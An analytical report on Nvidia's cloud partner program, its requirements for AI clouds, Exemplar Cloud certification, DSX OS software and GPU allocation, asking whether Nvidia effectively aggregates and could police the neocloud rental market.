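# Nvidia's cloud partner programs and DGX Cloud Lepton: does the chipmaker control the market for rented GPUs?

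## What are neoclouds, and what would it mean to aggregate them?

Nvidia designs the graphics processing units (GPUs) that companies use to train and run most AI models. Many buyers put the chips in data centers and rent them out by the hour, month or year rather than using them themselves. Companies whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI are called neoclouds. CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda are among the best known.

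Besides selling these companies chips, Nvidia certifies them through a partner program, owns shares in some, guarantees the debts of others and rents computing power back from companies that bought its GPUs. In May 2025 it launched DGX Cloud Lepton, a marketplace meant to send developers to GPUs that these companies own. There are hundreds of GPU clouds, which makes the market hard to monitor. If Nvidia's arrangements aggregate that market, Nvidia might be able to police it, and so might a government acting through Nvidia. Whether this is happening depends a good deal on who owns the machines and who has contracts with whom.

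### What customers rent

Training a large model takes far more computation than one GPU can supply, so customers usually rent a cluster, which is many GPUs wired together to work on the same job. *AI Neocloud Playbook and Anatomy* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), a guide from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a typical cluster of 1,024 Nvidia H100 GPUs in 128 servers, with eight GPUs in each. Three separate networks connect the servers. The fastest carries traffic between GPUs, which constantly exchange intermediate results during training. An ordinary network connects the servers to storage and the internet. The third is a slow management network that the operator uses to check temperatures and power draw and to reinstall a server's operating system.

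The management network lets the company that runs the cluster take a server back from a customer, but the company can learn little from heat and power readings about what the customer is computing. Many neoclouds also rent out "bare metal" servers, whole machines on which the customer controls the software, so the operator can see even less.

The cluster's 128 servers would cost about $35 million before networking, at the $270,000 each that Patel and Nishball give as a standard 2024 quote. Measured AI's *Neoclouds*, a mid-2026 newsletter survey of the industry, puts the rental price of an H100 at about $2.65 an hour on a one-year contract, so renting all 1,024 around the clock would cost about $24 million a year. A company that needs the cluster for three months, or has no data center to put it in, will rent.

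Renters use GPUs to train models, process data and run finished models for their own customers, according to *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025). Some are startups, a few of which have spent more than 80% of their initial funding on GPUs. Others are very large. Patel and Nishball write that Microsoft was spending about $200 million a month at neoclouds in 2024, despite having its own teams to build and run data centers.

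### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They rent out GPUs alongside ordinary servers, databases and many other services. Patel and Nishball also count Oracle and the Chinese companies Tencent, Baidu and Alibaba as hyperscalers. They leave out Meta, which had an enormous stock of GPUs in 2024 but did not rent them out.

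Hyperscalers can borrow more cheaply than neoclouds, but they tend to charge more. For *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?*, Nanos, Shan and Cheang (2026) tested more than 80 neoclouds and interviewed over 150 of their customers. They found that hyperscalers' discounted prices usually fall in the upper half of the market, while the better neoclouds come close to the cheapest quarter on large, long contracts. Hyperscalers also bill separately for technical support, at 3% to 10% of the monthly total. Some users of Amazon's cloud reported that tuning the network between GPUs took several engineers weeks or months. Nanos, Shan and Cheang modeled a total cost for a 2,048-GPU research cluster that was 61% higher at a hyperscaler than at a good neocloud. The gap was 10% for a big training cluster, but in that case they assumed that both charged the same price per GPU.

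In the quarter to October 25, 2026, Nvidia took in $107.6 billion from data center products, of which $60.1 billion came from hyperscale buyers and $47.5 billion from all others, according to the company figures in Tunguz (2026), *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, describes the second group as neoclouds and AI labs, but Nvidia defines it more broadly. On its *Q1 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), the company said that the hyperscale group covers public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies, and that the other covers AI clouds together with industrial and enterprise buyers. Companies can also change groups, as one unnamed company did in mid-2026 when Nvidia reclassified it as hyperscale because its business model had changed. The $47.5 billion, or 44% of the total, is therefore a rough upper limit on what neoclouds bought that quarter.

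### One GPU, from Nvidia to a developer

Server makers such as Dell or Supermicro are usually the first buyers of chips bound for neoclouds. *Segment Information*, a note in the annual report Nvidia filed in February 2026, separates direct customers from indirect ones, who buy through someone else. It lists server makers and distributors as direct customers and "neocloud builders" only as indirect ones. General cloud companies and AI model makers appear on both lists.

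The server maker owns the GPU until it builds it into a server and sells that server to the neocloud. This second sale is between the server maker and the neocloud, and Nvidia need not be a party to the contract. In June 2026, for example, Dell delivered the first rack of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips to CoreWeave. After the sale, the neocloud owns the GPU, though a lender may have a claim on it. Nebius took out a $775 million loan backed by its GPUs in July 2026.

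Next the neocloud needs a building with a very large supply of electricity. Measured AI found that the big neoclouds rent nearly all the space they use today, much of it from landlords that used to mine bitcoin and already had the power connections. The leases run for 10 to 15 years. Finally, a customer signs a contract with the neocloud to use the GPU for a set time. The customer owns none of the hardware and may not be the one who runs code on it.

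A site in Ward County, Texas, involves all these parties. Ionic Digital, formed out of a bitcoin miner's bankruptcy, owns the site and in October 2025 leased it for ten and a half years to the neocloud Nscale, which said it would install about 104,000 Nvidia GPUs there. Nscale's customer is Microsoft, which may take over the lease within 30 days if Nscale becomes insolvent. If Microsoft rents some of those GPUs to a developer, the developer's contract is with Microsoft, three or four steps away from Nvidia.

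Nothing in this chain of sales gives Nvidia a contract with the developer, or ownership of the GPU once it has shipped. Any hold Nvidia has over a neocloud must come from elsewhere, and the obvious candidate is the neocloud's need to order more GPUs. CoreWeave's annual filing for 2025, quoted in *Primary documents*, a collection of extracts from company filings, states that its data centers use only Nvidia GPUs because its customer contracts require them. The filing also shows that CoreWeave can switch between server makers more easily, without changing chips. Its largest single supplier accounted for 57% of its purchases in 2023 and 23% in 2025, a fall that *Primary documents* attributes to CoreWeave buying from a wider mix of server makers.

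### How scattered is the market?

SemiAnalysis publishes the most widely cited count as part of its ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds. The latest edition, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026), from September 2026, tracks 323 providers, up from 209 in November 2025, 169 in March 2025 and 124 in October 2024. SemiAnalysis reviewed 77 of the 323 and gave only 19 a medal, on a scale from bronze to platinum.

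The figure of 323 includes hyperscalers, marketplaces and government-backed projects as well as neoclouds, and part of the increase may come from SemiAnalysis searching more thoroughly. Some of the companies counted barely operate. The 2025 edition had a category for unavailable providers, including companies that had not launched a service, despite what their marketing implied. In 2024 Patel and Nishball wrote that most of the newer neoclouds had fewer than 10,000 GPUs or had yet to install any.

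The market is much less scattered when measured by capacity. SemiAnalysis's first ratings covered 26 providers, which together accounted for more than 90% of all rented GPUs by value, according to *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System* (Patel, Chen and Nishball, 2025). By November 2025 the firm had rated 84 providers with about 95% of the volume, leaving roughly 5% for the other 125 on its list. These figures are the firm's estimates and include the hyperscalers. Measured AI goes further, attributing the vast majority of neocloud revenue, which it estimates at about $12 billion a quarter, to six companies. That claim is hard to reconcile with its other numbers, since CoreWeave, the largest of the six, reported only $2.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026.

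Still, the general picture seems sound. Anyone who wanted to monitor most rented GPUs would need to deal with a few dozen companies, or with hundreds to monitor all of them. Some of those companies are tiny, but even 5% of a market this size is a lot of computing power.

### Brokers, marketplaces and software layers

Some companies own no GPUs but act as intermediaries between GPU owners and users. A broker, for example, finds a cluster for a customer, helps arrange the deal and takes a cut. Patel and Nishball compare brokers to real estate agents and note that the customer may not be able to see how large the cut is. Once the two sides have signed, the broker may have no further part in what happens on the machines.

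A marketplace lists many owners' GPUs in one place and lets customers choose among them, much as Amazon does for shops. The customer has an account with the marketplace, which usually also handles the payment. In a peer marketplace such as Vast.ai, a seller can be as small as one person with a single machine, so quality varies. Users told Nanos, Nishball and Shen that renting one machine through certain marketplaces was like playing "Russian roulette", with faults in anything from the GPU's drivers to the internet connection.

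A software layer instead gives a developer one set of commands for running work on several clouds, so the developer need not learn each cloud's own tools. If the developer already has a separate contract with each cloud, the software company sells no GPU time, and the developer would keep the right to use the machines even if that company shut down. SemiAnalysis's map of the industry gives management software its own heading, alongside brokers, platforms and aggregators, according to Blocks and Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis*.

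An aggregator, in this report, is a company that offers many providers' capacity through one interface. Patel and Nishball use the word more narrowly, for marketplaces. Our definition also includes software layers that offer GPUs the customer has not already rented elsewhere, but it excludes brokers who work by phone and email. Aggregating the neoclouds would mean putting most of their GPUs behind a single interface.

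Aggregating neocloud capacity is difficult because so much of it never reaches an open market. The big deals are private contracts lasting several years, and according to Measured AI the largest cover around 100,000 GPUs each. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes tying the company's spending directly to long-term demand already under contract. A marketplace can list only what is left over, and by September 2026 Nanos, Harshe and Kruse were writing that GPU supply had "gone to zero".

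### When an aggregator would be a control point

Export controls are government rules that require a license to supply certain goods or services to particular countries or users. In 2025, for example, the US government told Nvidia it needed a license to sell its H20 chip in China, and the company took a $4.5 billion charge, according to The Energy Mag's *Nvidia Revenue Tops $216B as Blackwell Ramp Lifts Data Center Sales* (2026).

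A government that wanted to apply rules like these to rented GPUs would look for a control point, meaning a place in the supply chain where one actor can see the use of GPUs and stop it. An aggregator looks like a natural candidate, but it is an effective control point only if it meets four conditions:

1. Most capacity passes through it. An aggregator with perfect knowledge of a twentieth of the market can police a twentieth of the market.
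2. Users cannot easily go around it. If a customer who fails a check can phone the neocloud and rent the same GPUs directly, the check costs that customer an afternoon.
3. Its operator can see who uses the GPUs and for what. A name on an account is a start, but the account holder may be renting the machines on to someone else, and a customer on bare metal servers can keep the work itself private.
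4. Its operator can cut a user off, and has reason to. The ability is partly technical and partly a matter of contract. The reason might be a law, a threat to the operator's own business or simple self-interest, and it has to outweigh the income from a paying customer.

The conditions partly conflict. Closer checks on customers would help with the third, but they also give customers a reason to go elsewhere, which makes the first two harder to meet. The fourth is difficult for any company that does not run the machines. A neocloud knows its customer's name and can reach every server through its management network. An aggregator without that access has to ask the neocloud to act, so its control over a user depends on how much influence it has over the neocloud.

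## What must a company do to become an Nvidia Cloud Partner?

Nvidia runs a membership program, the NVIDIA Partner Network, for companies that build, sell or rent out its products. It has 14 types of partner, from makers of cooling equipment to distributors. Nvidia's partner page defines an Nvidia Cloud Partner (NCP) as a company whose main business is offering hosted software and services that use Nvidia products. Neoclouds fit that description, and people in the industry sometimes use "NCP" to mean any neocloud, but Nvidia also admits companies that began in other industries, such as the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

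The definition is easy to meet. It includes no minimum number of GPUs and no requirement for a particular kind of data center. The demanding terms apply when a partner wants a better title or wants Nvidia as a customer.

### Getting in and moving up

The program has up to three levels, the highest of which is Elite. Registered partners put their staff through sales and technical training and get access to Nvidia's product, sales and marketing tools. Preferred partners also work toward training and revenue goals in return for further benefits. Nvidia does not publish the revenue goals. Its partner page also does not make clear which levels apply to cloud partners today, though the cloud company Vultr announced in 2023 that it had reached Elite.

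It is also unclear how a company joins. In *How to Become an NPN Partner*, a 2025 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, an AI company asked where to register and was told that it would need an invitation and could not apply. One forum reply is weak evidence, and the partner page uses "invitation-only" only for specializations, which are extra titles for selected partners. The page also doesn't state the grounds on which Nvidia would refuse or expel a company.

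The specialization for clouds is called Reference Platform NCP. Nvidia introduced it in October 2024 for selected partners that run large clusters, built them in coordination with Nvidia and follow a tested design, according to Nvidia's announcement of that design. Nvidia's specialists will also physically install and set up a partner's cluster, and its experts are available to help if something breaks later.

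Partners also get publicity. In June 2026 Nvidia promoted more than a dozen of its AI clouds by name on its blog and quoted the heads of three. In its public terms, Nvidia doesn't promise sales referrals or early access to scarce chips, though early access is probably what a neocloud would want most.

### The reference architecture, from server to data center

Nvidia's reference architecture is its design for a whole GPU cluster. Nvidia publishes the general plan in *Data Center Architecture*, but not the detailed hardware documents. *Supporting Documentation* lists seven of these by title, covering different servers, networks and storage, and a company has to ask an Nvidia representative for copies.

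The smallest piece is a compute tray, a flat server that slides into a rack. In Nvidia's GB300 system, each tray holds two general-purpose processors, four GPUs and up to eight data drives. A rack holds 18 compute trays, for a total of 72 GPUs, and nine trays of switches. The switches link the GPUs through NVLink, a proprietary Nvidia connection that lets them exchange data at very high speed.

Up to 16 racks, or 1,152 GPUs, make up a POD. A data center can have one to 64 PODs, for a maximum of 73,728 GPUs. It also has a "core" POD for storage, ordinary servers, firewalls and the computers that run the rest of the site.

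NVLink connects GPUs only within a rack. Outside the rack, the cluster uses three networks, as older clusters do. Each GB300 tray has four 800-gigabit connections to the network that joins GPUs in different racks, one 400-gigabit connection to the network for storage and customer access, and one 1-gigabit connection to the management network. The partner can use either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers, to connect GPUs across racks, but the storage and management networks always use Ethernet.

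Nvidia leaves more of the storage to the partner. It assumes that each site has a file storage cluster, treats a second type of storage as optional, and names several outside suppliers that could provide either. Other companies can also supply network equipment. Cisco, for example, publishes a cloud design that combines its networking products with Nvidia's GB300 racks.

The software comes in three layers. The lowest turns hardware into machines that customers can rent. The middle layer runs customers' programs across many machines, usually with Kubernetes, an open-source system. The top layer provides tools for training and running AI models. Nvidia sells or gives away products for all three, but its component guide describes them as optional, and a partner can get its operating system, Kubernetes and customer account system elsewhere. Through its AI Cloud Ready initiative, Nvidia tests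 whether other companies' software meets the same functional requirements.

A partner has less choice about the hardware and software closest to the GPU. Nvidia owns NVLink, Nvidia's software programs the NVLink switches, and the GPUs run on Nvidia's drivers.

All of this is advice for an ordinary member. Nvidia writes its software guide assuming that partners follow the hardware design "with minimal deviation", but the general definition of an NCP doesn't require them to. A Reference Platform NCP, however, must follow a tested design.

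### Terms for selling capacity to Nvidia

Nvidia's strictest public rules apply to partners that want to rent GPUs to Nvidia. The rules are in *NVIDIA Requirements for AI Clouds*, which first appeared in February 2026 and reached its fourth version on September 1. The document uses "must" and "shall" for mandatory requirements and "should" and "preferred" for non-mandatory ones.

| Area | Mandatory | Recommended or preferred |
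|---|---|---|
| Speed | Within 5% of Nvidia's target on every block of GPUs handed over (512, for example) | |
| Security | An outside audit (SOC 2), encrypted storage, and wiping of drives and memory between customers | Systems that detect intruders |
| Faults | Automatic detection, and a response to critical outages within 15 minutes at any hour | Automatic repair where it would not disrupt customers |
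| Monitoring | Nearly all required readings and logs available to Nvidia within 120 seconds | Delivery in a particular open format |
| Server consoles | At least read-only access for Nvidia | Interactive access |

The June 2026 version also required partners to have the software interfaces and network links ready 12 weeks before the GPUs arrived, and fast storage ready 8 weeks before. Nvidia aims to test every requirement, but some, such as reliability over a year, are hard to test in advance. For these, partners grade themselves and a review follows.

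A neocloud that wants Nvidia's business may have to change its whole cloud to meet the rules, not just the machines Nvidia rents, because Nvidia expects partners to offer the same services to all customers rather than build something special for it. The February version presented the rules as standards for cloud partners in general, although it too made them a condition for Nvidia's purchases. Nvidia has since published another guide for partners that host companies running AI models.

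If many partners adopt the same interfaces, an aggregator can more easily offer their GPUs through a single one. Nvidia would still be able to monitor only the part of a neocloud that it rents. As a customer, it receives logs of the network traffic on its rented machines and can check which ones are in use, but the same rules forbid a partner from letting one customer observe another.

### Exemplar Clouds

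In May 2025 Nvidia launched Exemplar Clouds to test how fast clouds run AI jobs, because clouds with the same GPUs can differ in speed and a buyer can't see this from their price lists. A cloud company runs a published set of standard jobs, and Nvidia compares the results with those of its own reference cluster. The jobs cover pretraining (building a model from scratch), fine-tuning (adjusting an existing one) and inference (running a finished one). To pass, a cloud has to reach 95% of the reference cluster's throughput (the amount of work done in a given time). Nvidia says it also looks at security, resilience and user access, but the 95% threshold is for speed.

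By June 2026, six cloud partners had achieved Nvidia's Exemplar Cloud status: CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius, Vultr and YTL. Nscale followed in July (Chowdhury, 2026, *Nscale achieves NVIDIA Exemplar Cloud status on NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*), and GMI Cloud (2026) announced in August that it had qualified. Nvidia now opens the scheme to all cloud providers, including hyperscalers. Microsoft's cloud had already qualified in February (Aznar, 2026, *Azure Recognized as an NVIDIA Cloud Exemplar*).

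That makes at least nine companies, out of the 323 GPU clouds that SemiAnalysis tracks. At the launch, Nvidia presented Yotta, an Indian company, as the first in the Asia-Pacific region to join, but Yotta was not among the six a year later.

Each certificate covers a particular type of GPU and kind of work. Lambda qualified for training on H100s and Nebius for training on the newer H200s, while CoreWeave qualified separately for training and inference on GB200 systems. A certificate for training on one type of GPU is of little use to a customer who wants to run a finished model on another.

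Nvidia wrote in a July 2026 article that its engineers, while preparing partners for the test, routinely saw partners' clusters perform 8% to 12% worse than Nvidia's reference cluster on the same training job with identical hardware. A cluster of 1,024 H100s rents for about $24 million a year, so a customer who loses 12% of the cluster's output wastes nearly $3 million a year.

The article traces four such cases to their causes:

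- A partner was renting out GB200 systems as virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on real ones. Each step of training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, took 12% to 14% longer than it should have. The processors were spending 24% of their time on one function, which made memory commands wait in a single queue. A hardware feature that lets virtual machines bypass the queue brought the speed back within tolerance.
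- An H100 cluster ran 12% slow, partly because a power setting kept idle processor cores from going fully to sleep. They used up power that the busy cores needed to reach full speed. Changing the setting recovered about 4%. Most of the rest came from moving background tasks away from the cores doing the training, which left a gap of 3%.
- A GB300 cluster looked healthy when the engineers tested single servers but had a 31% gap at 512 GPUs. The main cause was one setting in Nvidia's communication software, which had a default value of 1 and worked much better at 4. Nvidia's own reference cluster also sped up after the change, from 1.09 seconds per training step to 0.83.
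- On a cluster of B200s, training ran 13% to 53% below the reference. A file describing how the GPUs were connected existed on the machine but not inside the software container where the training job ran. The communication software guessed at the layout instead and gave no error message.

Nvidia chose these cases, does not report how many clusters it examined, and has an interest in showing that partners need its help. Still, the faults are specific enough for other engineers to check, and in the GB300 case the default setting was Nvidia's own. The article is also consistent with the trouble some of Amazon's customers had tuning their networks.

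The test seems most useful as a reason to find and fix such problems. Nebius credits the process with improvements for all its customers, including those who never use the tested hardware. The test is less useful as an independent rating, because Nvidia writes it, sets the target and helps the candidates pass. Nvidia also lists "drive consumption" as one of its aims.

### DSX OS

A company with thousands of GPUs needs software to prepare machines for new customers, wipe them afterward and spot failing ones. Nvidia built such software for DGX Cloud, its own cloud service. It now offers much of this software to partners as DSX OS, part of a set of products it announced in Taipei on June 1, 2026, according to Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Engineers the Agentic Data Center with DSX Software Control*.

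DSX OS is a collection of separate programs, despite its name. In its launch post, Nvidia encourages operators to start with whichever one they need most. Infra Controller prepares servers and isolates customers from one another. AI Cluster Runtime records combinations of software versions that are known to work together. NVSentinel detects faulty GPUs and moves work off their servers, which Nvidia says takes seconds rather than minutes or hours. Run:ai assigns GPUs to jobs, and Cloud Functions lets customers run models without managing servers.

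Most of the software programs are under the Apache 2.0 license, according to *NVIDIA DSX OS*, a guide by the software vendor Saturn Cloud. The license lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, so a partner could keep running its copy even after a dispute with Nvidia. Nvidia's documentation links to public code for programs including Infra Controller and Cloud Functions.

Run:ai, by contrast, comes with a license for NVIDIA AI Enterprise, Nvidia's commercial software package. Fleet Intelligence, which monitors the health and integrity of GPUs, is partly open. Nvidia has published the code for the agent, a small program that runs on the partner's machines, but the agent sends data to a managed service. Lambda is an early user of Fleet Intelligence.

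Nvidia names Crusoe, Nebius, Vultr and Yotta among the companies already running DSX OS components, but doesn't say what share of their GPUs is involved. The code is open but still partly tied to Nvidia's hardware, because Infra Controller relies on BlueField, Nvidia's line of network processors, to keep customers apart.

### Does Nvidia check who its partners are?

The public terms are almost entirely about technical quality. They do not require a company to reveal its owners, show that it has enough money to survive or find out who its customers are. The required SOC 2 audit covers security, availability and confidentiality. Partners selling to Nvidia must have disaster recovery plans and a process for compensating customers when service falls short, but Nvidia does not require a minimum amount of cash or limit their debt.

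The requirement closest to a rule about customers is that a cloud must be able to import lists of internet addresses linked to threats or embargoed places into its network filters. The filters can block connections that appear to come from an embargoed country, but they would not catch a customer who connects through another country, or a local company renting GPUs for someone abroad.

Nvidia may ask about all of this privately. Its contracts with partners are not public, and if it does invite every member, it can look into them first. But it admitted Megaspeed, a Singapore company that later came under US investigation, so any private checks may not work well. Under the published terms, a partner could meet every requirement and still rent to anyone the law allows.

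### Gains for buyers, dependence for partners

Many of these requirements benefit buyers. A known design reduces the risk that a new neocloud has wired its cluster badly, and the rules on wiping memory protect customers from whoever rents the machine next. Nvidia also requires partners to use standard Kubernetes, with no proprietary versions, and to let customers replace the cloud's default GPU drivers. Both rules make it easier to move work from one neocloud to another.

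This convenience has a drawback for partners, because a neocloud has less room to charge more than its rivals if customers can switch easily. Nvidia is one of those customers, so it gains from writing rules that make its suppliers interchangeable. The designs also make it harder for partners to leave Nvidia. A company that has built its halls around NVLink racks, trained staff on Nvidia's systems and advertised its Exemplar status would lose much of that investment if it switched to another maker's chips. Futurum Group raises the same concern about lock-in for buyers of the wider DSX range.

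The partner program is probably not the main source of this dependence, though. CoreWeave's customer contracts already require Nvidia GPUs, regardless of its partner status. Partners can also choose their own storage and most of their software, and can avoid some of Nvidia's network equipment.

The published terms also don't give Nvidia a way to cut off a partner's customers. Losing partner status would mostly hurt a neocloud's marketing, unless it also meant a longer wait for new chips.

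## How does Nvidia decide which clouds get scarce GPUs?

Nvidia's strongest hold over a neocloud probably comes from allocation, which means deciding who receives how many new chips, and when, while demand exceeds supply. Nvidia does not publish its allocation rules.

### What an early chip is worth

In early September 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, became the first customer to start up a cluster of Vera Rubin chips at CoreWeave. Cognition's model processed up to 4.8 times as much text on the new racks as on GB200 racks, according to *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (Patrizio, 2026). Both companies had an interest in reporting a large gain. But even if the true gain is half as large, a neocloud still waiting for its first Vera Rubin rack has nothing comparable to offer.

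Getting new chips early also helps clouds win the biggest contracts. Meta agreed in April 2026 to pay CoreWeave about $21 billion for capacity through 2032, including some of the first Vera Rubin systems, according to the software vendor CloudZero. A month earlier, Meta had signed a deal worth up to $27 billion with Nebius. Measured AI says that deal includes one of the first large Vera Rubin installations, from early 2027. A rival that gets the same chips six months later may find that the customer has already committed its money for years. Neoclouds can borrow more cheaply against long contracts, and so buy more chips.

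Short contracts pay even better per hour. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, put CoreWeave's revenue from three- to six-month contracts at about $40 million a year per megawatt, against $9.7 million to $18.7 million for neoclouds' five-year deals. One megawatt powers about 480 of Nvidia's GB300 GPUs, based on a ratio in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. If CoreWeave's short contracts are for similar hardware, they bring in roughly $9.50 per GPU-hour, compared with $2.30 to $4.50 for the five-year deals. At the short-term rate, a neocloud that got 1,000 GPUs three months before its rivals could take in about $21 million in that time.

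### How scarce are GPUs?

SemiAnalysis polls more than 100 buyers and sellers each month about the price of renting an H100 for a year, and reports the range that covers the middle half of the market. The table gives figures from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, with midpoints added.

| Period | Price per GPU-hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
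| April–June 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

Measured AI reported that this index rose from about $1.95 in May 2025 to $2.65 in May 2026. The starting figure matches SemiAnalysis's table, which ends in April 2026 at $2.40. The May 2026 figure therefore implies a rise of about 10% in a month, which is plausible because SemiAnalysis recorded a faster rise in February.

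The yearly comparison doesn't show that the price fell in between. The price of the H100, a chip first sold in 2022, then rose almost 40% in five months as demand surged, especially from AI agents. Until late 2025, most people in the industry had expected H100s to get much cheaper as the newer Blackwell chips arrived.

By spring 2026 many customers could not rent GPUs at any price. SemiAnalysis found that on-demand capacity, which customers rent without a long commitment, was sold out for every type of GPU. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none. Some renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

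Neoclouds raised their prices. Nebius announced a 29% increase for on-demand machines from June 1, according to MEXC's *Applied Digital, CoreWeave, Iren All Surge After Nvidia Drops a Big Number* (2026). CoreWeave was also raising its list prices while its finance chief told investors that its 2026 capacity was "largely sold out", according to Spheron's *CoreWeave GPU Pricing 2026* (2026). Its list price for an H100 was $6.16 an hour in August, more than twice the index, though most of its customers have contracts and pay less.

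Companies buying GPUs rather than renting them also had to wait. In June 2026 an order for 1,000 GPUs took 12 to 15 months to arrive, according to research cited in 中财网's *B200租金暴涨94% AI算力荒延续* (2026), a Chinese market report.

Autumn prices are harder to interpret. Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, reported an H100 rental price of $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% in a month. 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, attributed the rise to companies that could not get enough newer chips. By mid-October, one index of actual transactions stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The Ornn and transaction indexes cover different sellers and contract lengths, so the difference between $3.28 and $2.74 does not show that prices fell.

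Clearer signs that the GPU shortage was easing appeared at the end of November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*, also from The Information, cited brokers who said some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX, which rents out part of its huge stock of GPUs, cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. Parekh adds that new US limits on Chinese companies' use of rented chips may free up more chips.

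Other evidence suggests that GPUs are still scarce. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that GPU rents rose over the year even as the price of using AI models plunged. On December 4, 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) reported that Ornn's rental price for a B200, a Blackwell chip, had risen from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. It is too early to say that the shortage is over. If it ends, Nvidia will lose much of the influence it gets from allocating GPUs, though the newest chips would probably still be scarce for their first few months.

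Rents also reflect the shortage of working GPUs, and Nvidia controls only part of what a GPU needs to run. Early in 2026, computer memory cost four or five times as much as a year before. Server makers raised their prices by more than their costs had risen, and some neoclouds delayed or dropped planned clusters as a result. A neocloud may therefore lack GPUs because it is short of money, memory or electricity, rather than because Nvidia disfavors it.

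### What is known about the criteria

On an earnings call in February 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the clearest official account of how the company allocates scarce GPUs. He said that Nvidia tried to allocate fairly, and that it made no sense to send chips to a data center that was not ready for them. Nobody outside the company can check whether it allocates chips this way.

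"Fairly" could also mean several things, and Huang did not say which he meant. Filling orders in the sequence they arrived would favor companies with cash to commit early. Giving every buyer the same share of what it ordered would give buyers a reason to order more than they needed. Basing shares on past purchases would protect the biggest existing customers.

The readiness rule is more specific. To apply it, Nvidia has to know where a buyer plans to put the chips and when the building will have power. So it probably learns a good deal about neoclouds' sites before shipping anything, though not about the people who will later rent the machines.

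CoreWeave was the first cloud to offer the H100, H200, GB200 and GB300, according to Measured AI, and it received the first Vera Rubin rack. Nscale also has early access to Vera Rubin. Nvidia owns shares in both companies.

Being first to receive a new system can mean very little, however. A cloud can announce the arrival of a single Vera Rubin rack, but the rack's 72 GPUs are too few for a contract with Meta. The commercial advantage depends on how many racks arrive over the following months, and neither Nvidia nor the neoclouds publish delivery schedules. About three months also passed between Dell's delivery in June and the start of Cognition's cluster.

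Neoclouds' securities filings document their dependence on Nvidia. CoreWeave's customer contracts require Nvidia GPUs, so it would be badly hurt if Nvidia gave other clouds priority. CoreWeave's filing is evidence that Nvidia could harm it, but not that Nvidia has done so or threatened to.

Claims about Nvidia's motives are mostly inferences. The best known comes from a podcast interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, reported by 龙 in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力*. Patel argued that Huang hates the idea of hyperscalers owning everything, because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. He said that selling a GPU to CoreWeave or Crusoe today weakens those rival chips in five years, so Huang needs to steer allocation toward the neoclouds. Activant Capital, an investment firm, likewise writes that Nvidia allocated supply to the neoclouds early and so helped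 create another group of buyers.

Patel's firm regularly talks to buyers and sellers of GPUs, so the opinion is informed, but it is still an outsider's interpretation of what Nvidia wants.

Clouds may also have to queue at server makers such as Dell, which may have some say in who gets the early machines. When CoreWeave receives the first rack, outsiders can't tell how much of that decision was Nvidia's.

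### The favoritism charge

Critics accuse Nvidia of several things, and the evidence varies. The mildest accusation is that Nvidia favors neoclouds over hyperscalers. Doing so would serve its interests, and *Nvidia Ruffles Tech Giants With Move Into Cloud Computing* (Fitch, 2025) suggests that its investments in CoreWeave and Lambda are partly insurance against the hyperscalers' own chips. But hyperscalers still accounted for 56% of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October 2026. That share rules out the idea that Nvidia starves them of GPUs, though Nvidia could still be favoring neoclouds, since hyperscalers might have ordered far more than they received.

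A more serious accusation is that Nvidia punishes customers who buy from its competitors. Jonathan Ross, who then ran the rival chipmaker Groq, told The Wall Street Journal in early 2024 that customers feared their Nvidia orders would arrive late if Nvidia learned they were talking to other suppliers. Ross was a competitor repeating what unnamed customers had said. Customers could also have this fear even if Nvidia has never delayed an order for this reason, and it would affect their buying much as an actual threat would.

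Some clouds sell competing chips and remain on good terms with Nvidia. Vultr rents out GPUs made by AMD, Nvidia's closest rival, and AMD co-led an investment in the company in December 2024. Crusoe announced a large purchase of AMD chips in 2025. Both clouds had Nvidia's Exemplar status by June 2026. But Nvidia gives up much less by granting a certification than by allocating scarce chips, so these cases count only against the crudest version of the charge, that Nvidia punishes every cloud that deals with a rival.

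Nvidia could also have good reasons to serve CoreWeave first. The table sets four possible explanations against the evidence.

| Explanation | What supports it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of building | CoreWeave says it designed its systems so that customers can use new racks within days | Equally fast builders waiting longer for similar orders |
| Ready power | CoreWeave had over 1,000 megawatts running in early 2026, Lambda under 100 | Early chips going to companies with nowhere to install them |
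| Following Nvidia's design | Vera Rubin NVL72 comes as a whole rack, so the site has to suit it | Priority for buyers who add Nvidia equipment that the racks don't need |
| Loyalty | CoreWeave uses only Nvidia GPUs | Clouds that also sell AMD chips getting Nvidia's just as early |

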